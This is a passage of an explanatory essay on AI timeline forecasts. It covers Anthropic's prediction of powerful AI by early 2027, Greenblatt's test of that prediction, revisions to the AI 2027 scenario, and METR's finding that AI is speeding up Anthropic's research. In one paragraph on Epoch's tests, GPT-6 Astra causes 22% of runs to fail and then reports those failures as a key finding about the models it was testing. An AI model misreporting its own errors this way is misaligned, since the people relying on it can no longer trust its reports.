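- The submission also contains a flat prediction that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", meaning by January 2029.
- On its website, Anthropic summarised the submission with the words "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027".

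Most people quote the last version. It cites Amodei's essay as its source, although the essay contains only the weaker "could". Anthropic may have summarised the essay carelessly, but Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held something like this forecast.

Anthropic's description of powerful AI includes other abilities besides Nobel-level skill in most disciplines. The system could use any software or website that a person working at a computer can use, and could work on complex tasks by itself for hours, days or even weeks, asking for guidance when needed. It could also control laboratory equipment, robots and factory machines through digital connections. In his essay, Amodei added that each of the millions of copies could work at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

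Someone could argue for years about whether a given system fits that description. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tried to settle the matter in advance. In late 2025 he set out a test in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, after first working out what a country of geniuses would be able to do:

1. **AI research.** It could advance AI with almost no human help, at least about as fast as human researchers would.
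2. **Other science.** In most scientific fields, it could take over nearly all the research that people at any one company or laboratory can do remotely.
3. **Office work.** It could do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely. There might be enough copies to do more than a quarter of all such work in America at once.

Greenblatt would call the forecast false if AI obviously could not do *any* of these things by the start of July 2027. He took "early 2027" to mean the first four months of the year and added two more to be generous. The AI only has to exist by then, so Anthropic could keep it secret, although he would expect strong public evidence fairly soon.

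This test is lenient in two ways. It leaves out robots and factory machines, and if an AI could do only one of the three things, the forecast would be neither clearly false nor clearly true. The most likely such case is an AI that can run AI research but still does ordinary office work badly.

Greenblatt also had to guess how confident Anthropic was. "We expect" normally means a chance of more than half, while "could" might mean only a quarter. He settled on about 50%, and gave his own estimate as about 6%. Anthropic's Brier score, where lower is better, is then 0.25 whether or not the forecast comes true. Greenblatt's is 0.0036 if the forecast fails and 0.88 if it succeeds.

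### Did AI write 90% of the code?

The forecast about early 2027 can't be judged until July 2027, so Greenblatt looked for earlier predictions by the same people and found one. In March 2025 Amodei said that within three to six months AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code", and that within twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code". The first deadline fell between June and September 2025.

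Amodei defended this forecast in an interview with Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, saying it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and a number of companies it works with. Greenblatt's understanding was that it had not come true, though he called the situation "somewhat complicated". They could disagree because Amodei had not specified whose code he meant or how to count it.

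| What "90% of the code" might mean | Result by September 2025 |
| --- | --- |
| All the code that anyone in the world writes | Missed |
| Code that Anthropic's engineers add to its products and systems | Disputed: Amodei says yes, Greenblatt thought probably a majority |
| Anthropic's code including scripts that people use once and discard | Closer, since AI wrote a larger share of these |
| 90% of the work that programmers do | Missed |

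Amodei's original remark didn't name a company, and most listeners would have taken it to be about code in general. On that reading he was wrong. Just before giving the number, he said "what we are finding", which could suggest that he had Anthropic's own experience in mind. But he shouldn't get full credit for a forecast that depends on a favourable reading of one phrase.

Counting lines is also a poor way to measure progress towards powerful AI. According to Greenblatt, Anthropic's employees reported that Claude was making them only 20% to 40% faster at a time when it was probably writing most of their code. These figures are easy to reconcile. Suppose an engineer spends 30% of the day typing code and the rest designing, reviewing and talking to colleagues. If AI takes over 90% of the typing and its part takes no time at all, the engineer saves 27% of the day, and works

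1 ÷ (1 − 0.27) ≈ 1.37 times as fast

Amodei had made a similar point himself, saying that programmers would still need to specify what an app should do and judge whether a design was secure, until AI learned to do those things too. So even if the forecast had been exactly right, it would have shown much less about powerful AI than it seemed to.

The forecast of "essentially all" the code by March 2026 is harder to judge, because Amodei said only that it "may" happen. Three months after that deadline, he wrote that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies". That is less than "essentially all", but it is a large change from 2022, when models could barely write a coherent line of code.

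### The checkpoints for 2026

Greenblatt could find no other predictions from Anthropic about what should happen on the way to powerful AI, so he made some on its behalf. He started with the scenario in *AI 2027*, in which AI reaches roughly that level in September 2027. He estimated that real AI in October 2025 was about as good as the scenario's AI in June 2025, which is 27 months before powerful AI arrives in the scenario. If Anthropic's forecast meant March 2027, only 17 months were left. He therefore compressed the scenario's timeline to about 60% of its length and used the new dates as his predictions.

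| Date | Research engineers work as if they were | What AI can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | 1.3 times as fast | Starting point |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times as fast | Usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast | Usually completes tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast | Usually completes tasks that take many months; does the job of a junior research engineer with some management |
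| December 2026 | No longer needed | Does all research engineering |
| February 2027 | | Does all AI research |
| March 2027 | | Powerful AI |

Working "three times as fast" here means that AI is as valuable to the company as having every research engineer think, type and talk three times as fast. AI progress itself would speed up less, because it also depends on computing power and good ideas. Greenblatt estimated that even a tenfold speed-up of engineers might make AI progress only about 70% faster.

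This estimate is one of his main reasons for giving powerful AI such a low chance of arriving by early 2027. If AI had to be very good at engineering before it could greatly speed up AI research, the speed-up would come too late to produce powerful AI by then.

His other main reason was the trend in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a given reliability. If the trend continued, AI would succeed half the time at 16-hour tasks by the end of 2026. METR's tasks are tidier than real ones, so Greenblatt halved the figure to estimate what AI could do inside an AI company. By that estimate, AI would go from tasks of about 1.5 hours in October 2025 to tasks of about 8 hours in December 2026, doubling every six months. If "many months" means at least three months of full-time work, meeting the September checkpoint would take more than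 eight doublings in eleven months, or one every five or six weeks, which is more than four times as fast as the trend.

Greenblatt gave several reasons why powerful AI might take even longer than the trend implied:

- METR compares AI with good engineers, but replacing all engineers means beating the best ones at the hardest tasks. In other fields, AI has often taken more than a year to go from beating decent professionals to beating all of them.
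- AI may be able to do almost everything in a job long before it can do the last few things, and it cannot replace people entirely until then.
- Even after AI does all the engineering at an AI company, it might take another one to four years to reach powerful AI.

A breakthrough could make progress much faster, but Greenblatt thought that breakthroughs large enough to break the trend happen about once a decade.

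He had some sympathy for one objection. In the eighteen months to late 2025, AI had gone from barely doing any software engineering on its own to being fairly good at it. Someone who saw that change, and didn't trust a trend line based on only a few years of data, might reasonably expect another eighteen months to be enough. This is partly why he gave a 15% chance that AI would be making engineers more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026.

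### How 2026 compares

Greenblatt's own median forecast for December 2026 roughly matched the table's March 2026 row. He expected engineers to be about 1.75 times as fast and AI to typically complete tasks that take nearly a day. AI has exceeded that forecast in several respects.

Pachocki's automated research intern arrived in the same month as Greenblatt's checkpoint for an AI that could do a junior research engineer's job. Latent Space, whose writers had early access to GPT-6 Astra and ran more than 20 billion tokens through it, called it one of a new class of models that are "fully capable AI Engineers". Neither Pachocki's label nor the testers' praise measures how much faster anyone works. But Greenblatt had expected such an AI to take far longer, since he thought progress would be three to four times slower than the checkpoints implied.

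In the compressed timeline, AI would also complete huge software projects from scratch around October or November 2026, if the results were easy to check. November's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis is arguably such a project, but it is only one success, and it was partly guided. The checkpoint requires AI to succeed most of the time.

Greenblatt clearly underestimated how fast AI companies' revenue would grow. He expected it to reach about $100 billion, annualized, by May 2027. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached that figure by July 2026, ten months early. Customers were evidently finding more uses for AI than he had expected, although revenue doesn't measure what AI can do.

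The doubling of Anthropic's pace is the most important surprise because it casts doubt on one of the reasons for Greenblatt's 6%. He thought engineers would have to become more than ten times as fast before AI progress sped up that much. If AI's help is the main cause of the doubling, as Amodei believes, either engineers are already working far faster than Greenblatt expected or AI helps research in ways he didn't account for. Extra computing power or a backlog of good ideas might also have contributed, as gw suspects in OpenAI's case.

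Still, there is no sign that AI has taken over all research engineering, which the timeline requires by this month. In late November Amodei was proposing speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement", which suggests he didn't think it had happened yet.

The other two abilities in Greenblatt's test look further away. In October 2026, Epoch AI tested how much of its own work AI can do by giving six models 11 realistic tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Its researchers graded the results against a checklist of what they would expect from an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

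*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. The models did better at clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than at work that needs judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 put too much information into it, while Epoch's designer produced a clean, simple chart.

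Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have been meeting the easier requirements, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that AI is 65% of the way to doing the job. They also say that Epoch would have rejected every piece of this work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it. But they removed a simple chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that task.

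In November Epoch repeated the exercise with newer models. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six models met the standard for an employee on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, the same as its predecessor in October, while Claude Fable 5.2 reached 82%. Two of the Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a datacentre. In research tasks, though, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important results. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

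This is strong evidence that the models on sale in November 2026 are not powerful AI. Epoch's standard was that of an ordinary employee at a research organisation, which is far below a Nobel Prize winner's. Yet a model from the same family had just helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and "prove unsolved mathematical theorems" was on Amodei's original list of things that powerful AI would do. Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about using AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI", as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. It is far better than people at some things and worse at others. Anthropic's forecast requires Nobel-level ability across most disciplines, so exceptional ability in mathematics alone doesn't satisfy it.

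Epoch's results are weaker evidence about AI research, the ability for which the forecast could most easily still hold. The work that AI companies most want to automate involves a lot of coding and data analysis, and the models Epoch tested did comparatively well at both. The companies also use models that outsiders can't test. Linford reports that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model proved a quantum computing conjecture, open since 2008, by its third day of work.

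Mowshowitz thinks there is a substantial chance, though less than 50%, of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. Greenblatt places powerful AI a step beyond that, and Anthropic's forecast requires it by the end of June. Mowshowitz's view therefore implies a much lower chance that Anthropic's forecast comes true, though Greenblatt's estimate of 6% now looks low if AI really has doubled the pace of its own development.

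Anthropic has also made its forecast slightly harder to meet by delaying its next model by at least six weeks, and the speed limits that Amodei wants would add further delay. Greenblatt's test makes no allowance for this lost time. A six-week delay could reasonably explain why powerful AI arrived in August 2027, but not why the forecast was wrong by several years.

Anthropic's forecast is still open. The period Anthropic named has begun, Greenblatt's deadline is almost seven months away, and the prediction that powerful AI will arrive during Trump's presidency could come true as late as January 2029.

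## AI 2027: dates moved later in 2025 and earlier in 2026

Greenblatt took his checkpoints from *AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and three co-authors published on 3 April 2025. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since revised their own forecasts several times, in both directions. They have usually published their reasons, so it is much easier to find out why their dates moved than why Musk's or Amodei's did.

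### What the scenario described

AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. In mid-2025 companies begin selling AI agents that look impressive in demonstrations but bungle ordinary tasks. Late that year OpenBrain builds the biggest datacentres in the world, and it trains its next model with 200 times the compute used for GPT-4. During 2027, AI goes from automating all the company's coding to superintelligence. The story has two endings, one in which the race continues and a more hopeful one in which people slow it down.

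AI 2027 is built around the year its authors thought most likely for AGI, although their median estimates were later. Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2031, so he thought there was about an even chance that the story was four or more years too early.

Many readers took the scenario seriously because Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had made several correct predictions in an earlier one. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, he predicted export controls on AI chips, training runs costing $100 million, and models that reason step by step before answering.

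### How the two forecasters' medians moved

The table shows the dates by which each forecaster thought AGI was 50% likely to have arrived, as reconstructed by the AI Futures Project. The project now uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI, an AI that matches top human experts.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | About 2070 | |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | |
| November 2020 | 2030 | |
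| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| First half of 2022 (Lifland: July) | 2029 | 2050 |
| December 2022 | 2027 | |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| February 2025 | 2028 | |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July to August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The older entries are rough. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance of human-level AI by 2040, and 2070 is a later guess at the median date this implied. His November 2020 figure was for the point of no return.

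Kokotajlo and Lifland pushed their dates back after April 2025 by much less than they had brought them forward before then. Kokotajlo's median moved earlier by more than forty years between 2018 and 2022, and Lifland's by 29 years between 2021 and the publication of *AI 2027*.

Lifland's reasons for his dates varied in quality. In 2021 he chose a late date partly because he suspected that people who work on AI safety are biased towards early ones. In July 2022 he moved his date ten years earlier after AI did much better than he expected on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU. He has forgotten exactly why he moved from 2038 to 2035 in mid-2024, but thinks one cause was spending a lot of time with people whose dates were earlier, which is much weaker evidence about AI than the benchmark results.

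### Why the dates moved later in 2025

In February 2025, Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028, crediting an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. They had estimated when AI would master a set of benchmark tasks, then added time for the gaps between those tasks and real work. Kokotajlo suspected he found this convincing because of "the pretraining slowdown", the period in which OpenAI's loss hardly fell. He moved his median again in August after talking to Greenblatt, and in November he said events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario.

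Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033 in July 2025. He cited corrections to the computer model that he and Jurkovic had published with *AI 2027*, and evidence of "downlift", meaning that AI tools could make programmers slower.

A computational physicist who writes under the name titotal had recently gone through that model's code and found serious problems. The model forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, a more demanding version of the Automated Coder. A superhuman coder can do the work of a company that has 30 copies of each programmer, all as good as its best one and thinking 30 times as fast. One version of the model estimated the date by extending the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete.

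The forecasters gave about a 40% chance to a steady trend, in which the horizon doubled every 4.5 months. They gave about the same chance to an accelerating trend, in which the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before. Under the accelerating trend, all the doublings together can never take longer than

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months

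The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting length. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 billionths of a second, the model's median date for a superhuman coder moved to 2035, but its most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

The accelerating trend also made the forecasters' disagreements look less important than they were. Lifland thought a superhuman coder would need a time horizon of ten years, while Jurkovic thought 1.5 months would be enough. Lifland's requirement is 80 times as long, which is about 6.3 more doublings. Those doublings take 28 months on the steady trend but less than eight on the accelerating one.

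The AI Futures Project expects acceleration because, if AI will eventually beat people at tasks of any length, its time horizon must at some point become infinite, which a steady trend never does. But this argument doesn't justify choosing 10% over 3% or 20%, and titotal objected that the model included no uncertainty in the figure. Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and agreed to several changes, though he and titotal still disagreed about method.

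In December 2025 the group replaced the model. With Lifland's inputs, the old model's accelerating version had given January 2027 for a superhuman coder, and the new one gave December 2031. The AI Futures Project explains the five-year difference like this:

| Change to the model | Delay |
| --- | --- |
| New estimates of the inputs, mostly about time horizons | About 1 year |
| Less help with research from AI that falls short of a superhuman coder | About 2 years |
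| Slower growth in computing power and staff | About 1 year |
| Allowing for the computing power that experiments need | About 1 year |

The largest change partly corrected a mistake about diminishing returns. The old model implied that if AI doubled researchers' speed, software would improve twice as fast forever. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so working faster also means reaching the hard ones sooner. The old model also had a bug in how it estimated the help AI would give between 2025 and the arrival of a superhuman coder.

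Only about 0.6 years of the five-year delay came from AI's measured time horizon growing more slowly than expected. The group says that correcting and improving the model changed its views more than new evidence did. The 2025 delay is therefore weaker evidence that AI progress was disappointing. There is also good reason to distrust the model's precise dates, since fixing it could move them by five years.

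In April 2025, Lifland's own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the model's December 2028, because he assumed the model contained mistakes he hadn't found yet.

### How the newspapers reported the delay

Newspapers covered the new model in January 2026 as if the group had abandoned a confident prediction. The Guardian, The Independent, The Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all mistakenly compared the old modal year with the date from a single run of the new model.

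The Washington Post also compared the old mode with new medians that Kokotajlo had posted on social media. This smaller mistake still adds about a year to the delay, because his old median was 2028. Inc. magazine claimed in a headline that Kokotajlo had predicted AI "would end humanity in 2027", but he had never been confident about the year, and one of the scenario's two endings was hopeful.

The group has since changed its website to show Kokotajlo's inputs by default instead of Lifland's.

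### How the December 2025 model works

The replacement, called the AI Futures Model, simulates AI progress inside a leading company in three stages.

**Stage 1: automating coding.** The model starts with METR's time horizon and extends the trend to the length of task that the user thinks an Automated Coder could handle. It then adjusts the trend because growth in computing power and staff may slow down, AI may speed up the research, and each doubling of the time horizon may be easier than the last. When Kokotajlo switched off the third adjustment and left his other inputs alone, his date for the Automated Coder became five years later, 2034.

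In **Stage 2**, AI automates research taste, which is skill at choosing which directions to explore, picking experiments and learning from the results. Once AI writes all the code, a company can set up experiments much faster, but it still has a limited number of chips to run them on. So progress depends more and more on choosing the right experiments. The stage ends with a Superhuman AI Researcher, whose taste matches that of the best human researcher.

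In **stage 3, the intelligence explosion**, AI does all the research, and the question is whether it can keep improving itself faster and faster without more chips. Better research taste makes each experiment more valuable, but good ideas become harder to find. To compare the two effects, the model calculates how long AI takes to double the speed of research, and then how long the next doubling takes.

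Suppose the first doubling takes six months. In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so ten doublings would take

6 × (1 − 0.7¹⁰) ÷ (1 − 0.7) ≈ 19 months

With the new model's median inputs, each doubling takes 1.2 times as long as the one before if taste is the only thing improving. Ten doublings would then take about 13 years. The actual time would be shorter because computing power would also grow. Nobody has measured this ratio, which determines whether progress explodes (at 0.7) or gradually slows (at 1.2). The doublings get faster in 38% of the new model's simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in the old model.

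With Lifland's inputs, the model gave a 26% chance of going from an Automated Coder to superintelligence within one year and a 43% chance within three. He raised these to 30% and 60%, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy.

The AI Futures Project admits that many of the model's inputs are "intuitive guesses". Kokotajlo trusts the model less for predicting the intelligence explosion than for predicting the date of the Automated Coder, and thinks its reliance on METR's trend is a weakness. It isn't clear whether an Automated Coder needs a time horizon of one month or a hundred years, and measuring long horizons is very expensive because METR has to pay people to do the same tasks.

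### How closely events have followed the scenario

In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo checked the scenario's predictions for 2025. They found that AI was progressing at about 65% of the predicted pace on the measures they could quantify, and that most of the other predictions were on schedule.

The results varied widely:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain.
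- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- OpenAI was worth $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading companies reached that value in the scenario.
- The time horizon for coding grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the original model. But the group had drawn the curve on its published graph wrongly, and compared with that curve the pace was only 0.66. Anyone who used the graph to check the forecast would have thought that AI was well behind schedule.

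Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own predictions but didn't choose a flattering average. They grouped similar predictions together. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The pace can be turned into dates with simple arithmetic. In the scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence between the start and the end of 2027, which are 21 and 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, everything takes 1 ÷ 0.65 times as long:

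21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months, which is December 2027

33 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 51 months, which is June 2029

By July 2026 more results had come in, and the estimate rose to about 75%. In August the group put it at 70–90%.

| Pace compared with the scenario | Full coding automation | Superintelligence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 65% | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | April 2028 |

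These dates assume the pace stays the same. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the 65% range moved later, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The calculation also assumes that a scenario that was roughly right about AI agents in 2025 will be roughly right about an intelligence explosion, a much less familiar kind of event. Being 65% right about the first eight months is only modest evidence for that assumption.

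### Why the dates moved earlier in 2026

The group published three updates in 2026, each moving its dates earlier. It also changed the milestone it emphasised, so the rows below are not all comparable.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder, median | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder, median | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
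| August 2026 | Automated Coder, median | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, median | End of 2028 | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably in 2027 | Probably in 2027 |
| November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 | 35–65% before 2028 |

In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that agents had improved at coding faster than they expected. METR had revised its time horizon measurements, and new models were still following the fast trend that began in 2024. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him so much that he lowered, from three years to one, the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need. At a steady four months per doubling, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

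Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) also found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of four measures of AI ability. The April move therefore had better evidence behind it than most of the 2025 moves, which came largely from correcting the group's own model.

By August the group had found a way to rely less on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the part above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would mean an uplift of about 20. The wait is then

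5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

which leads to May 2028. The full model gave similar dates whether the group used uplift, time horizons or revenue.

The weak point in Kokotajlo's formula is the starting figure for how much AI speeds up programmers. In a METR study, programmers were only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, although METR thought this was too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff estimated an average of 4 times. The formula gives a wait of almost three years with a starting figure of 1.2 and just over one year with 4.

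### What METR found at Anthropic

The biggest change came in November, after an eleven-week investigation of Anthropic by METR, the independent evaluator that found the company's pace had doubled. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR examined data on released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees.

Using Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, METR estimated that models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It was confident that growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025.

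The figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when one includes other companies' models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the result depends heavily on unreleased models. From public models alone, one could argue that Anthropic's pace was unchanged apart from a single leap with Claude Mythos. Most of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear right answers, so progress on messier work may have sped up less.

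Outsiders can't check the most important evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, particularly on the 80%, because its reasons for that figure were redacted.

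METR has some independence from Anthropic. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). It also publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), finding it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its own early warning threshold.

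### From a doubling to a forecast for 2027

Lifland and colleagues calculated that if METR was right, AI's help alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. (Attributing 80% of a doubling to AI gives 1.74 if the causes are multiplied and 1.8 if they are added.) They had published their previous forecasts less than three months earlier. Even the most aggressive version of the model, which used Kokotajlo's inputs, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

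The speed-up was also five months ahead of the scenario, although AI had been improving more slowly than predicted. Both could be true if AI at a given level helps researchers more than AI 2027 assumed.

They then estimated the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
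| Extend the trend in how much faster staff say they work | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the model's simulations that match METR's findings | February 2027 |

The February date is the least convincing. A speed-up of 1.7 was very unlikely under the model, so the simulations that match it are unusual, and AI research tends to take off quickly in them. If METR's estimate is too high, this method selects the wrong simulations and gives a date that is too early. When the group also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later.

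The straight-line estimate is more informative because it does not assume that progress will accelerate further. It still depends on the recent pace being real and lasting for most of another year.

Kokotajlo's forecast for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved earlier by about a year, and Lifland's changed much more. In August, Lifland had thought the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, had a 50% chance of arriving by January 2030. METR's report was the largest reason for the change.

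The new forecast is more aggressive than the original, although the update's title, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, could easily suggest a return to the earlier forecast. In April 2025, both authors' medians for AGI were after 2027, but in November 2026 they gave TED-AI roughly even odds of arriving before 2028.

### Is AI causing the acceleration?

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if AI alone has nearly doubled Anthropic's pace, it must have made the company's researchers far more than twice as fast. She works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted evidence.

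1. Models improve because of larger training runs and better methods. If only the methods are improving faster, they must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace.
2. Finding better methods takes both researchers and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the researchers speed up, they must work about 4 to 9 times as fast, the square of the previous figure.
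3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months researchers need to be faster still. She suggests about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at about 12 times. Greenblatt's 2025 estimate also fits, since he thought making engineers ten times as fast would speed up AI progress by about 70%.

Tadepalli first wrote an explanation of METR's report that largely agreed with it, but he changed his mind within weeks. He doubts that automated research leads quickly to superintelligence, and he thinks AI's part in the acceleration is much smaller than METR's 80%.

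The staff's figure of 12 came from informal polls on the messaging service Slack, in which people answered with emoji. Tadepalli tested what such numbers would mean, using a formula of Greenblatt's in which research progress is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

If AI made every researcher seven times as fast, the first term would grow by a factor of 7^0.55, or about 2.9. Losing 91% of the computing power would shrink the second term by about the same factor. Anthropic should therefore be willing to give up 91% of its experimental computing, or 98% of its researchers, to keep its best AI. Tadepalli doubts that anyone at Anthropic would agree to either trade.

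OpenAI asked its own researchers a question like this. They typically said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. By the same formula, the latest AI makes them about 1.3 times as fast as they were with GPT-5.2 and speeds up overall progress by only 10–12%. The full benefit over having no AI must be somewhat larger, but it would have to be many times larger to reach 7.

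Tadepalli's other explanation is growth in computing power for experiments, which METR did not rule out as it did faster growth in training compute. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, and doubling their experimental compute would by itself make progress about 1.24 times as fast. Tadepalli (2026) later estimated in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI accounted for less than half of the acceleration. In that case, AI would have sped up progress by a factor of at most about 1.4 or 1.5, instead of 1.7.

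His argument is about Anthropic's incentives, and he has no data on how many chips its researchers got. METR's team saw far more of the company's records and still settled on 80%, but that figure was tentative, and the emoji polls are very weak support for it. AI's help is probably a substantial cause, but an outsider has no good way to choose between 40% and 80%.

If AI is the main cause of the acceleration, each improvement helps produce the next, and progress should keep accelerating. If more chips are the main cause, progress can keep accelerating only while Anthropic can get more of them, and it competes for them with every other AI company.

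Tadepalli also mentions Google DeepMind, which had seemed to be falling behind but has recently released models that compete with the best. If AI's help with research were decisive, the companies with the best internal models should have pulled further ahead. He accepts that this is only mild evidence, since DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models. He suspects that people reacted strongly to METR's report and paid much less attention to evidence like this pointing the other way.

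### Delays that people choose

A date can also move because people decide to slow AI development. The AI Futures Project's August and November 2026 forecasts assume that nobody does, so they would not be wrong if governments stopped development next spring and no Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in 2027.

In 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, which proposes that the United States and China agree to a "verified slowdown" and delay superintelligence until 2040. Axios' *First look* reports that companies would also have to be open about everything except the trained models, so that outsiders could check their work. The year 2040 is the group's goal for the delay, not its new forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

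People who want a slowdown benefit from alarming dates, so there is reason to suspect November's forecast. But the group moved its dates later throughout 2025, even though doing so weakened its case and brought it embarrassing headlines.

Smaller delays have surprisingly little effect. Besides postponing its next model, Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, ran these measures through the group's model:

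| Measure | Median delay |
| --- | --- |
| Anthropic's six-week postponement | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new model | About 2 weeks for a Superhuman AI Researcher and 4 weeks for TED-AI |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | About 2 months for a Superhuman AI Researcher and 3.5 to 5 months for TED-AI |

The postponement causes so little delay because Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six weeks, and what they learn goes into the model when training begins. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the forecasting model's figure. During a waiting period, researchers continue to use the previous AI model, which is only a little worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and gets a similar answer for superintelligence, a delay of 37 days for the 14-day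 wait. This is a useful check on the calculation, but not on whether the forecasting model is right.

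## Short-range AI forecasts that can already be scored

Rerunning a forecasting model can catch arithmetic mistakes, but testing whether the model is right means comparing its predictions with what happens, and superintelligence hasn't arrived yet. Forecasters therefore also predict things for the next one to three years, such as the best score on a maths test or the revenue of the leading AI companies. The results come soon enough for people to learn from their mistakes. They might also help settle arguments about superintelligence, as long as the people who disagree about it also disagree about the next few years.

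### What superforecasters and experts expected in 2022

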